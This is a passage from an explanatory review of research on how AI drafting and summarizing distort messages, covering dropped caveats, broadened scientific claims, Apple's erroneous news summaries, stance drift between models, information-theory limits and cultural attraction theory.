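| The full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| 20 bullets, plain prompt | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| 20 bullets, decision-aware prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |

With the plain prompt, flips were more than four times as common as with rereading. To find out why, Lee and colleagues broke the filings into single facts and had a model label each one as a headline result, context that affects how to read a result, or boilerplate. Context made up 25 percent of the facts in the filings but only 9 percent in the bullets. When the researchers added the missing context back to summaries that had flipped a decision, the original decision returned in 37 percent of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate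 or random facts restored it in 16 to 19 percent. Missing context therefore explains some of the flips, but most remained even after the researchers restored it. In a smaller test that allowed up to 40 bullets, flips still stayed well above the rereading rate.

The decision-aware prompt told the summarizing model that another model would make an investment judgment from the bullets alone, and that the bullets should lead to the same judgment as the source. It also told the model to include the comparison that gives each number its meaning, and caveats where they would change the interpretation. This reduced flips on the filings by about a third, but the improvement on earnings calls was small enough to be chance. The prompt also described the judgment the researchers were going to measure, whereas an email program usually has no information about what the recipient will use a summary to decide.

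Even with this prompt, the summaries omitted some important qualifications. On one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's management said its opportunity in Golden Dome, a planned American missile defense system, was fluid and could not yet be quantified. One bullet in GPT-5.4 mini's summary read, "Munitions and Golden Dome are the main new upside." The summary also left out a warning that older programs could still cause problems. Gemini was neutral after reading the full transcript but predicted a gain after reading the summary.

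A flip is a changed decision, not necessarily a worse one, but the paper includes some evidence that the lost material had value. In a commercial forecasting product, the correlation between predicted and actual returns was about an eighth lower with plain summaries than with full documents, based on the percentages Lee and colleagues report. The larger limitation is that the investors in the main experiment were models. A human analyst who already knows the company might remember the missing caveat, or might trust a fluent summary just as readily.

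### Scientific findings that grow broader

In the financial study, qualifications disappeared from around the claims. A summary can also make the claim itself broader. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They counted a conclusion as broad if it had at least one of three features:

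- It described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in each model's summaries, first with a plain request and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | With accuracy instruction |
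|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 36 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | not tested |

The accuracy instruction made summaries less accurate for every model tested with it except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as trying not to think of a pink elephant makes a person think of one, but they did not test this. The prompt that helped in the financial study was much more specific about what to keep. That may explain why it worked better, although the two studies also used different models and tasks.

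Some of the broadened claims could affect treatment. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the dose, the duration and the comparison. Other changes that counted as broadening are trivial, such as replacing "was associated with" with "is associated with", which many readers would take to mean the same thing. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that broad statements can be justified, and they measured departures from the original rather than false claims.

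The comparison with people used 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'. Odds differ from probability, so if 30 percent of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, this ratio would imply that about 68 percent of the AI summaries did. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. However, the comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

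Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, so all ten models are now old, and the experiment does not appear to have been rerun with current ones. The closest newer test suggests that the tendency had not disappeared, though it had models rate sentences rather than write summaries. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated general scientific claims higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred unquantified claims for reporting science, while the human participants disliked them.

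The text the AI receives may already have lost some of its caution. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that, in some fields, a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study tested only one model, but it suggests that a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the research even before further relays remove more hedges.

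### Apple's news alerts and email summaries

The best-known errors in a consumer product come from Apple's notification summaries. In December 2024, some iPhone users received an alert under the BBC's name with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. The summaries also misstated headlines from Sky News, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Willison (2024) describes one of these, in which a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu became "Netanyahu arrested". As with "Client review moved to Thursday", the summary turned something that might happen into something that had happened. Headlines are especially vulnerable to this because they are already summaries, and a single word such as "warrant"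 may be the only qualification.

In January 2025, Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps and put those for other apps in italics. That July, it brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26, its next iPhone software, as an option labeled as AI-generated (MacRumors, *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps*, 2025). The setup screen warned in red, "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines" (9to5Mac, *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*), but a general warning doesn't help a reader work out which summary is wrong. Apple said it had improved the summaries, and the full release of iOS 26 kept them. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 still lists summaries of long or stacked notifications.

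An independent test found subtler problems in the model that runs on Apple's devices. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that, across 900 ambiguous social scenarios, the model invented an association 15 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a Google model a third of its size. Most of the invented associations followed stereotypes. The scenarios were ambiguous by design, so the 15 percent figure does not apply to ordinary messages. In summaries of 200 made-up news stories, the model mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53 percent of the time if the person was white and more than 80 percent of the time if the person was Hispanic or Asian. Each mention may be accurate, but mentioning some ethnicities more often than others still gives a skewed picture.

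MarTech Series' *Study Finds Apple’s AI Email Summaries Can Alter Message Emphasis* describes 60 tests of Apple Mail's Summarize function on two iPhones. North Coast Communications, the consultancy that ran the tests, advises organizations on their messages and therefore has an interest in the problem. It took four texts, including the Gettysburg Address and a State Department press release, and sent five versions of each three times.

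A paragraph's position had the clearest effect on the summary. When the consultancy moved a paragraph from the end of a text to the beginning, the summary reflected that paragraph in 75 percent of tests, even if it wasn't the main message, according to the consultancy's president (Silverman, in *AI email summaries are rewriting your message*). Summaries of shortened emails still dropped important context in 7 of 12 tests.

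The two accounts disagree about how much the summaries varied when the email stayed the same. Silverman calls the summaries of identical emails "considerably different" and quotes three opening sentences from summaries of *Federalist No. 51*: one describes what the Constitution does, one prescribes how to design a government, and one reports what the Federalist Papers argue. According to the MarTech Series account, most repeat summaries stayed stable. If summaries vary without any edit, some changes that followed an edit may have been chance. Lee and colleagues measured this kind of variation by running models on the same document more than once, but the consultancy's accounts give no comparable figure. The result for moved paragraphs is more convincing than the rest because the content that moved was what appeared in the summary. Famous texts are also poor stand-ins for work email, because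 Apple's model sometimes seemed to draw on prior knowledge of them. The phones ran iOS 18.6, which is two major versions old.

### When AI summaries match human ones

People also omit some details and overstate others. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' notes against transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in the first collection and 7.1 in the second. Missing facts were the most common discrepancy in the first collection, but some clinicians also recorded uncertain statements as fact, as when "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis. The standard was stricter than ordinary medical practice, in which clinicians can leave out details on purpose to keep a note concise.

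Some direct comparisons have found AI summaries about as good as those by experts. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), specialists answered clinical questions with short research summaries, then rated one another's summaries and those of three AI systems without knowing who had written which. Experts and Claude Sonnet scored almost the same for correctness, at 9.14 and 9.12 out of 10, and tied for conciseness. The experts scored higher for completeness and usefulness, but the differences were not statistically significant. Even so, raters chose the expert's summary as the best of four in 26 of 50 evaluations. GPT-4o scored significantly lower than the experts on every scale.

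Other medical studies are more favorable. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* found that AI summaries had about as many errors as human annotators' summaries and more often assessed the quality of the research. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, AI summaries of cancer research were largely faithful to the originals and, with suitable prompts, tended to be more readable than experts' versions. A panel of models did much of the grading, although human experts checked the results. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports that result for summaries of guidance on knee rehabilitation, but cautions that its sample is too small to show that AI and expert summaries are equivalent.

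These results make it hard to argue that AI is generally worse than a person at condensing a text. They are less useful for judging email summaries, because nobody would otherwise have written one for Priya. Without the AI, she would have read her manager's four paragraphs, skimmed them or left them for later, and none of these studies compares a summary with skimming. The summary left her less informed than a proper reading would have, but it made little difference if she would have skimmed past "probably" anyway.

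## What happens when the two steps are combined

The blog post *The AI Heat Pump* (2025) compares using AI to both draft and summarize a message to a heat pump, because a few bullet points expand into an email and then contract into bullet points again. It warns of "two very fallible intermediaries" and asks whether sending the bullet points would be better.

When AI pads a message and then summarizes it, people tend to conclude either that the summary removes the padding and gives the recipient roughly what the sender typed, or that two steps must lose more than one because every step loses something. The two most direct experiments on the combined steps use debate positions and arithmetic instead of email.

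### Multiplying the errors

In this invented example, a message can be for a proposal, against it or neutral. The drafting AI preserves a "for" message 80 percent of the time and otherwise makes it neutral. The reading AI preserves "for" 90 percent of the time and otherwise makes it neutral too. The same rates apply to "against" messages, and neutral messages stay neutral.

A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each starting stance (rows) to each resulting stance (columns). The table below shows three matrices side by side. Each cell gives the percentages that end up for, neutral and against.

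| Starting stance | Drafting | Reading | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | 80 / 20 / 0 | 90 / 10 / 0 | 72 / 28 / 0 |
| Neutral | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Against | 0 / 20 / 80 | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0 / 28 / 72 |

A message that starts as "for" stays "for" only if both steps preserve that stance, which happens in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of cases. The other 28 percent turn neutral, either in drafting (20 percent) or in reading (0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent). Multiplying the two matrices gives the percentage for every pair of starting and final stances.

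Errors can also cancel. If a message could take only two stances and each step independently reversed 10 percent of messages, 81 percent would keep their original stance because neither step changed it, and another 1 percent because the second step reversed it back.

The calculation assumes that the reading error depends only on the draft's stance, so the 90 percent applies to every "for" draft, whoever wrote it. This assumption fails when texts with the same stance differ in clarity. The 90 percent may come from tests on blunt emails by people, while the drafting AI fills its "for" drafts with concessions. If the reading AI recognizes only 60 percent of those drafts, the sender's stance survives in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 percent of cases. The error can also favor the sender, because a draft that counts as neutral may still lean toward the sender's position. If the reading AI picks up that lean in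 a quarter of such drafts, survival rises from 72 to 77 percent. Multiplying error rates from separate studies of drafting and summarizing is therefore unreliable.

### Debate positions passed through two models

In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) measured both steps together. They took 112 propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", from a collection of debate topics. For each proposition, they gave a model one of five stances, from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", and asked for an argument of at most 100 words that did not name the stance. In a separate call, with no access to the first, the same model read the proposition and the argument and picked one of the five stances. They ran this 100 times for each proposition and stance, or 56,000 times per model.

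The main measure, the stance preservation rate, is the average probability that the second call recovers the original stance. Random guessing would score 20 percent, and none of the nine models reached 70 percent with the standard prompts. The table gives the rates in percent. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, counts a stance as preserved if it stayed in the same category (for, neutral or against), even if its strength changed.

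| Model | All stances | Agree strongly | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Disagree strongly | Same side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 96 | 60 | 80 | 17 | 90 | 95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 | 95 | 51 | 85 | 16 | 94 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67 | 86 | 67 | 68 | 64 | 52 | 85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59 | >99 | 15 | 70 | 14 | 98 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 93 | 11 | 72 | 31 | 78 | 84 |
| Qwen3-A3B | 55 | 94 | 27 | 40 | 44 | 68 | 83 |
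| Gemma 3n E4B | 52 | 60 | 35 | 92 | 11 | 62 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51 | 37 | 77 | 44 | 10 | 89 | 77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44 | 62 | 48 | 31 | 24 | 53 | 68 |

In seven of the nine models, the most common change was from a mild position to a strong one, which the paper calls polarization. With GPT-5.4, "Agree" became "Agree strongly" 78 percent of the time, and "Disagree" became "Disagree strongly" 86 percent of the time. In every model, strong positions became mild less often than mild positions became strong. If the errors came only from difficulty in judging strength, they should have gone in both directions about equally.

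Reversals were the most common change for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma, at about 18 percent of all trials. They were much rarer for GPT-5.4 (1.8 percent) and GPT-4.1 (0.5 percent). Some neutral arguments also ended up taking a position, which happened in 30 percent of cases for GPT-5.4.

A change from "Agree" to "Agree strongly" lowers the preservation rate as much as a reversal does, which makes the better models look worse than most people would judge them. If changes in strength are ignored, GPT-5.4's rate rises from 59 to 92 percent. Strength can still matter at work. If "I'd lean toward the cheaper supplier" reaches a colleague as a firm recommendation, the colleague will still know which supplier the sender prefers but may stop looking at the alternatives.

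This drift is the opposite of the pattern in the essay experiment on money and happiness, where heavy AI use was associated with neutral essays. The instructions may explain the difference, since every prompt here specified a stance, while some of the essay writers may have given the model only a topic. A 100-word argument also has little room for qualifications.

### Which step caused the drift

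To separate the two steps, Liu and colleagues had nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about one proposition, "The use of AI should be abandoned", and label their stances without AI help. When the most common human label differed from the original stance, the researchers attributed the drift to drafting. When GPT-5.4's label differed from the human one, they attributed it to reading. Both could happen to the same argument. There were 20 arguments for each original stance:

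| Original stance | Changed in drafting | Changed in reading |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

All 20 arguments that should have mildly supported abandoning AI opposed it instead. One of them began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." The human readers labeled that argument "Disagree", and GPT-5.4 labeled it "Disagree strongly". A sender who mildly favored abandoning AI would have come across as firmly against it, because the AI draft reversed the sender's position and GPT-5.4 then read the reversed position as stronger than the human readers did.

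The paper suggests that models may misread a cautious argument in favor of a position as an argument against it, and that they sometimes mishandle negation. This proposition may also be unusually hard to support mildly, since someone who wants somewhat less AI doesn't want to abandon it. Across all 112 propositions, GPT-5.4 reversed "Agree" in only 7.6 percent of trials.

Individual people gave the most common human label 74 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5.4. The comparison slightly favors the people, because each person's answer helped decide which label was most common. The test shows that both steps can cause drift, but with nine readers and one proposition, it can't show how much each step usually contributes.

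### Prompts that helped and prompts that didn't

Liu and colleagues tried several changes on GPT-4o mini, which started at 57.0 percent. Shuffling the answer options over five readings gave 56.9 percent. Providing three worked examples at each step gave 57.3 percent, and telling the model to check and revise its work gave 58.6 percent. Having it name its chosen stance before the matching letter gave 55.9 percent, based on the rates for the individual stances, although the figure in the paper's text is 58.9 percent.

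Checking helped GPT-5.4 slightly more, raising its rate from 59.3 to 61.3 percent, or to 63.7 percent when it was prompted to check as an impartial reviewer. Adding medium reasoning effort, which has the model work through a problem before it answers, made the only large improvement, raising the rate to 77.5 percent.

Nearly all the total gain was in the mild stances. "Agree" went from 15 to 72 percent and "Disagree" from 14 to 67 percent, while "Neutral" fell from 70 to 61 percent. When strength was ignored, GPT-5.4 scored 92 percent with the standard prompts, 88 percent with the reviewer prompt, and 91 percent with the reviewer prompt and reasoning. The reviewer prompt alone raised reversals from 1.8 to 6.3 percent of trials, and adding reasoning cut them to 0.8 percent. Together, the reviewer prompt and reasoning made the pipeline much better at conveying how strongly someone holds a view,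 but no better overall than the standard prompts at conveying which side they are on.

The experiment differs from ordinary email. Its sender supplies only a stance, whereas a real sender usually types some content and can correct the draft. The reading model is given the whole argument and assigns it a label, so the experiment doesn't test what a summary would leave out. The study also includes no arguments written by people, who might be just as bad at making "Agree" sound different from "Agree strongly" in 100 words.

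### Arithmetic sent as a story

When an opinion is misunderstood, it can be hard to tell whether the text or its reader is at fault. In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Apple researchers Suau, Ferrando and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using arithmetic, which has exact answers. One model turned an expression into a short word problem without mathematical symbols, and a second model tried to recover the expression from the word problem alone. The researchers tested 2,450 expressions with every pairing of 16 models, including each model with itself.

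A mathematical expression can easily lose its structure when it is put into prose. For example, the invented problem "A crates hold B bottles each, and C bottles break" could stand for A × B − C, if C bottles break in total, or A × (B − C), if C bottles break in each crate. However capable the second model is, it can only guess which expression the first model started from.

Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 92.9 percent of the expressions from word problems written by GPT-5, the highest rate of any pair. The rate was 88.5 percent with the roles swapped and 91.3 percent when GPT-5 read its own problems. A model could be much better at reading than at writing. Gemma 3 27B recovered 64.8 percent of the expressions from Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems, but Gemini recovered only 4.4 percent from Gemma's. When the four commercial models wrote the problems, the rate fell from 88 percent for expressions with three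 operations to 71 percent for those with eight.

At least 73.6 percent of the failures began with the writing model. Suau and colleagues attributed a failure to the writing model only if none of the 16 readers recovered the expression. In the small human test of stance drift, by contrast, reading changed 53 of the 100 labels and drafting changed 26. Much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A word problem either determines the expression or doesn't, but gauging the strength of an opinion takes judgment, and readers can get it wrong even when the text is clear.

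These figures don't translate into error rates for email, because the models ran with reasoning turned off and one misplaced operation counted as a complete failure. The closest equivalent in an ordinary message is a nested condition, such as "pay the invoice if the auditors approve it, unless the amount has changed". If the draft makes it unclear what "unless" applies to, the recipient's AI can't work it out from the text.

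### Competition for room in the summary

Neither experiment includes a real summary. A summary has limited room, so any content the drafting AI adds can displace something the sender wrote.

Suppose a sender's note has 8 content units, the drafting AI adds 8 more, and the summary has room for 6. If the summarizing AI picked units at random, half of its picks would on average be the sender's, so 3 of the sender's units would get through. A summary of the note itself would have carried 6. In general, if the sender supplies *s* units, the draft adds *a*, and the summary holds *r*, then random selection delivers

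*r* × *s* / (*s* + *a*)

of the sender's units on average, as long as the draft has at least *r* units. The chance that any particular one survives falls from 6 in 8 to 6 in 16, and the chance that all six places go to the sender's own units is 1 in 286.

Random selection is only one possibility:

| What the summarizing AI does | Sender's units in the summary |
|---|---|
| Summarizes the note itself | 6 |
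| Summarizes the draft, ranking the sender's points first | 6 |
| Drops 4 added pleasantries, then picks at random | 4 on average |
| Picks at random from the whole draft | 3 on average |
| Ranks the added units first | 0 |

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models rank information when they summarize, with basic facts such as a study's focus and the condition being treated appearing even in ten-word summaries. This ranking helps the sender when the main point is something that messages of that kind usually contain, but it helps less when the point is unusual, such as the instruction to Priya that the cost slides matter most. The invented Wednesday deadline, however, is the kind of detail one would expect in a summary of a work email.

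How much room the AI's additions take up in a summary depends on what they are. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), a study of email replies on phones, found that all the AI writing features it tested made replies longer. Some of the extra text was harmless, such as closing lines, which a summary can drop without losing meaning. Only one email from the tool that generated whole messages lacked a closing line, compared with 14.3 percent of the emails written without AI.

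AI text may also be more repetitive. *The Statistical Signature of LLMs* (2026) found that file compression shrinks AI-written text more than human text of similar length, and that AI text becomes more compressible as it gets longer. This suggests that a summary could remove some of the extra words without losing much. However, file compression works by finding repeated patterns, so it can't distinguish a false deadline from a real one that is just as short and unrepetitive.

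The financial study by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, gives some support to the idea of competition for room. Its 20-bullet summaries of earnings calls kept more of the context than those of quarterly filings. The call transcripts were shorter, so more of their facts fit in 20 bullets. Calls and filings also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

A summary that grows with the message leaves more room for the sender's units. If it always held three-quarters of the message's units, the summary of the 16-unit draft would hold 12, and random selection would again keep 6 of the sender's 8 units on average. A preview under a subject line can't grow with the message.

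### What a summary cannot restore

Information theory limits what the summary can repair. The mutual information *I*(*M*; *D*) measures how much the draft, *D*, reduces uncertainty about what the sender means, *M*. If the review's move to Thursday is equally likely to be firm or tentative, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. A draft that always shows which one the manager meant removes the full bit, while a draft that says "moved to Thursday" in both cases removes none.

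The data processing inequality says that

*I*(*M*; *S*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*)

whenever the summarizing AI works from the draft alone. The proof in *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) adds up in two ways what the draft and the summary together reveal about the meaning:

*I*(*M*; *S*) + *I*(*M*; *D* | *S*) = *I*(*M*; *D*) + *I*(*M*; *S* | *D*)

The bar means "given". The last term is zero, because someone who already has the draft learns nothing new about the sender from the summary. The second term can't be negative, so the first term can't be larger than the third.

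Suppose each step confuses a firm move with a tentative one 10 percent of the time. The draft then carries 0.53 bits of information about the manager's meaning, and the summary carries 0.32. A better summarizing model could raise the summary's figure to 0.53 at most. The model could add "probably" to every summary, but the word would then appear whether or not the manager was unsure.

The limit applies only when there are no other sources of information. If someone wrote in an earlier email that the client hadn't replied yet, a summary of the whole thread can restore the uncertainty the draft lost. Priya can do the same if she remembers that this client often reschedules. A model's training is a weaker source because it provides information about what people usually mean, not what this manager means today.

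### When the summary does undo the padding

If the draft contains all of the manager's points, the inequality allows a summary to remove the padding and return exactly those points. The summarizing AI would have to separate them from the additions, which the draft doesn't mark. It can easily recognize a greeting as padding, but not a made-up deadline. And if the draft left out "probably", no summary of that draft alone can reliably restore it.

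A second step may not add to the loss. Under the inequality, loss cannot shrink, but it can stay the same. Meaning drift, unlike loss, can even decrease. If Priya's summary had left out the invented deadline, she would have been closer to what her manager meant than someone who had read the whole draft and believed the deadline.

This is consistent with the theorem, because mutual information measures what an ideal reader could infer. An ideal reader of the full draft would allow for how often assistants make up deadlines, but Priya takes the deadline at face value. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the message is correct. A model that reversed every yes and no would lose no information in this technical sense, because a reader who knew about the reversal could undo it, but every other reader would get every answer wrong.

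Real readers also have limited time and skill. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that depends on what a particular reader can do with a text. By this measure, processing can create usable information. The paper's main example is encryption. An encrypted message contains everything the original does, but a reader who can't decrypt it gets almost nothing. In the same way, a hurried colleague may learn more from a two-sentence summary than from a careful four-paragraph email, and a drafting AI may help by spelling out a manager's private abbreviations.

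*From Source Reconstruction to Predictive State Preservation* (Wang and Dai, 2026) gives a mathematical way to divide up the errors that remain. Its theory concerns a receiver that predicts something from a message and from context it shares with the sender. The theory separates what was lost on the way from what arrived but the receiving model failed to use. It further divides the receiving model's failures into the limits of that type of model and the shortcomings of the particular model in use. A better model might catch a "probably" that Priya's AI overlooked in the email, but if the word never reached the email, it can only be recovered from another source. In this framework, losing details that don't affect the prediction does no harm, so it suits summaries that drop pleasantries.

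The summarizing AI may have no way to tell what the recipient will need. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) raises this problem for AI memory systems, which condense text before anyone has asked a question about it. It lists details that are often needed later but easily lost, including exact values, rejected options, negation and units. Work emails contain the same kinds of details, and someone may ask about a rejected supplier weeks after the summary left it out.

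The number of times a text is condensed also matters. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), AI agents passed what they had learned to new agents over a series of handoffs, a longer chain than two-ended mediation. New agents with the complete record did about as well as the agents whose experience it described. On the tasks where handoffs lowered performance most, writing each 300-character note from the previous note instead of the full record caused 70 and 82 percent of the loss for the two stronger models. It caused 40 percent for a weaker model, and condensing the full record once did just as much damage. An email that one AI drafts and another summarizes may be condensed only once, which limits this kind of loss.

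### Do AI readers favor AI writing?

The calculations so far treat AI-written text like any other text, but models may handle it differently. To test this directly, researchers could have people and models write emails with the same content units, summarize all of the emails with the same AI, and count the units that remain in the summaries. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which models choose between texts.

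In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) showed models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by AI, and asked which product they would recommend. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, seven of the eight models chose it between 79 and 96 percent of the time, while the smallest model chose the two versions about equally often. Research assistants who judged similar pairs chose GPT-4's version only 28 percent of the time. The gap was less clear for abstracts of scientific papers, because people also preferred GPT-4's versions, choosing them 60 percent of the time.

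This could mean that each model favors its own writing, in which case it would matter whether sender and recipient used the same assistant. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, tested this with data from a later version of the experiment, in which five models each wrote descriptions and judged their own and the others'. After accounting for each text's general appeal and each judge's habits, models chose their own text over the human one only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could be chance. The analysis would very probably have detected an effect of 5 points. All five models did share a preference for AI writing. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and so has a business interest in the answer, but the analysis uses the original researchers' public data. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

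The arithmetic experiment fits this result, since its best pair combined models from two different companies. Using the same assistant to draft and summarize a message therefore offers no obvious protection against changes in meaning.

A preference for AI-written text could lead an AI inbox to show a polished email before a plain one with the same content. It could also affect automatic quality checks. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models acting as judges prefer AI-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two have little wording in common. A model that checks a summary may therefore approve it partly because of how it is written.

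An older experiment by Tan and colleagues, which Żatuchin reanalyzed, suggests how invented details could survive both steps. Models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. They relied more on passages they had written themselves, and showed almost as strong a preference for passages by a model from the same family. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage repeats what the model already treats as true, so the models may prefer familiar claims rather than familiar style. If summarizing models behave similarly, when the sender's AI guesses a plausible detail, such as a deadline the day before a meeting, the recipient's AI may find it equally plausible and keep it in the summary.

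## Why retelling pulls different texts toward similar forms

When the sender's AI guesses a deadline and the recipient's AI keeps it, both systems move the message toward what work emails usually contain. People do something similar when they retell a story. According to cultural attraction theory, which comes from anthropology, people mostly reconstruct what they receive instead of copying it. Their reconstructions tend to err in the same directions, and the errors accumulate as more people pass the content on. An attractor is a form that different texts move toward when people or programs repeatedly transform them.

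The theory concerns many retellings, and the two AI experiments described below ran for 50 and 15 rewrites. An email that one AI drafts and another summarizes goes through only two steps. Long chains make small tendencies visible, but they can exaggerate what happens to a single message.

### Reconstruction instead of copying

The anthropologist Dan Sperber developed the theory in the 1990s. In *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture* (1996), he described communication as a process of transformation, in which an exact copy is the special case of zero change.

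*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a lecturer who misspells a word. A student who knows the word writes it correctly in their notes, so the standard spelling survives. If students copied what they saw, the mistake would spread.

Such corrections produce a common form only if people make them in the same direction. Children hear "red" used for many shades, but human color vision makes one region of red stand out, so most children settle on roughly the same typical red. No region of "crimson" or "indigo" stands out nearly as much, and people's ideas of those colors vary more.

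Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares the process to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than its original. If someone keeps copying the copies, the page eventually turns black. After that, every copy matches its original, and someone who arrived then would think the machine worked. Similarly, an assistant that returns a bland, polite email almost unchanged may still alter a blunt one heavily. Morin adds that random distortions don't have this effect. A copier that darkened some pages and lightened others would produce errors but no common result.

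### Bartlett's vanishing ghosts

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the main method for studying such changes, serial reproduction, in his book *Remembering* (1932). One person reads a story and later writes it down from memory. The next person reads only that version and does the same, and so on. Researchers now call this kind of experiment a transmission chain, and the participants can be people or AI models.

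Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story. A young man joins a war party, realizes that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise after something black comes out of his mouth. By the end of one chain, the ghosts had disappeared and the man died of a wound. Another character, who had originally refused to go because his relatives didn't know where he was, now refused because his elderly mother depended on him. The mother resembles the "scheduling conflict" that an assistant might add to an apology, since both are ordinary reasons that weren't in the original.

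### How attraction differs from selection

Traditions can also survive because people copy them accurately and prefer some to others, much as natural selection favors some genes. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) contrasts baby names with the story of Cinderella. Parents choose a name from those already in use and copy it exactly, so names become more or less common without changing. Hardly anyone retells Cinderella word for word, but memorable parts such as the pumpkin coach reappear in each telling.

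Selection and transformation can both affect email. An AI inbox selects among messages when it decides which to show first, while a drafting assistant transforms them. Only transformation can create new forms. When models revised the student essays on self-driving cars, their versions ended up in a part of the plot where no human essay lay, which could not have happened by choosing among the students' own essays.

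Claidière and colleagues illustrate attraction with invented numbers for the word "data", which English speakers might pronounce "dar-ta", as in Latin, or "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five new uses of the same one. Each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", because some listeners adapt the word to English sound patterns, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts as one in a thousand uses, it reaches 86 percent after 40 steps and stays there. The whole shift comes from people turning one pronunciation into the other, since both are copied at the same rate.

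According to Claidière and Sperber's *Cultural Attractors* (2024), researchers now generally accept that selection and attraction can both shape culture but still disagree about how much each contributes.

### The mathematics of convergence

Take a property of a text that can be measured, such as its length or how positive it sounds. A simple model of retelling is

next value = *I* + *s* × present value

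Here *s* is the share of any difference between two texts that remains after a retelling, and *I* is the amount the reteller adds regardless of the text. The value *x* stops changing when *x* = *I* + *s* × *x*, so the fixed point is *I* / (1 − *s*).

With *I* = 2 and *s* = 0.5, the fixed point is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The table follows three texts toward it.

| Retellings | Text starting at 8 | Text starting at 4 | Text starting at 0 |
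|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 4 | 3.75 |

Each retelling halves the distance to 4. After *k* retellings, the remaining distance is the original distance times *s* to the power *k*. The first and last texts started 8 units apart and are 0.5 apart after four retellings. The text that started at 4 has not changed, like the black page in Morin's photocopier.

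Texts converge only if *s* is below 1. If *s* is exactly 1 and *I* is 20, each retelling adds 20 words to every message, so a long message and a short one still differ in length by the same amount. A bias that all texts share therefore doesn't make them more alike unless it also reduces the differences between them.

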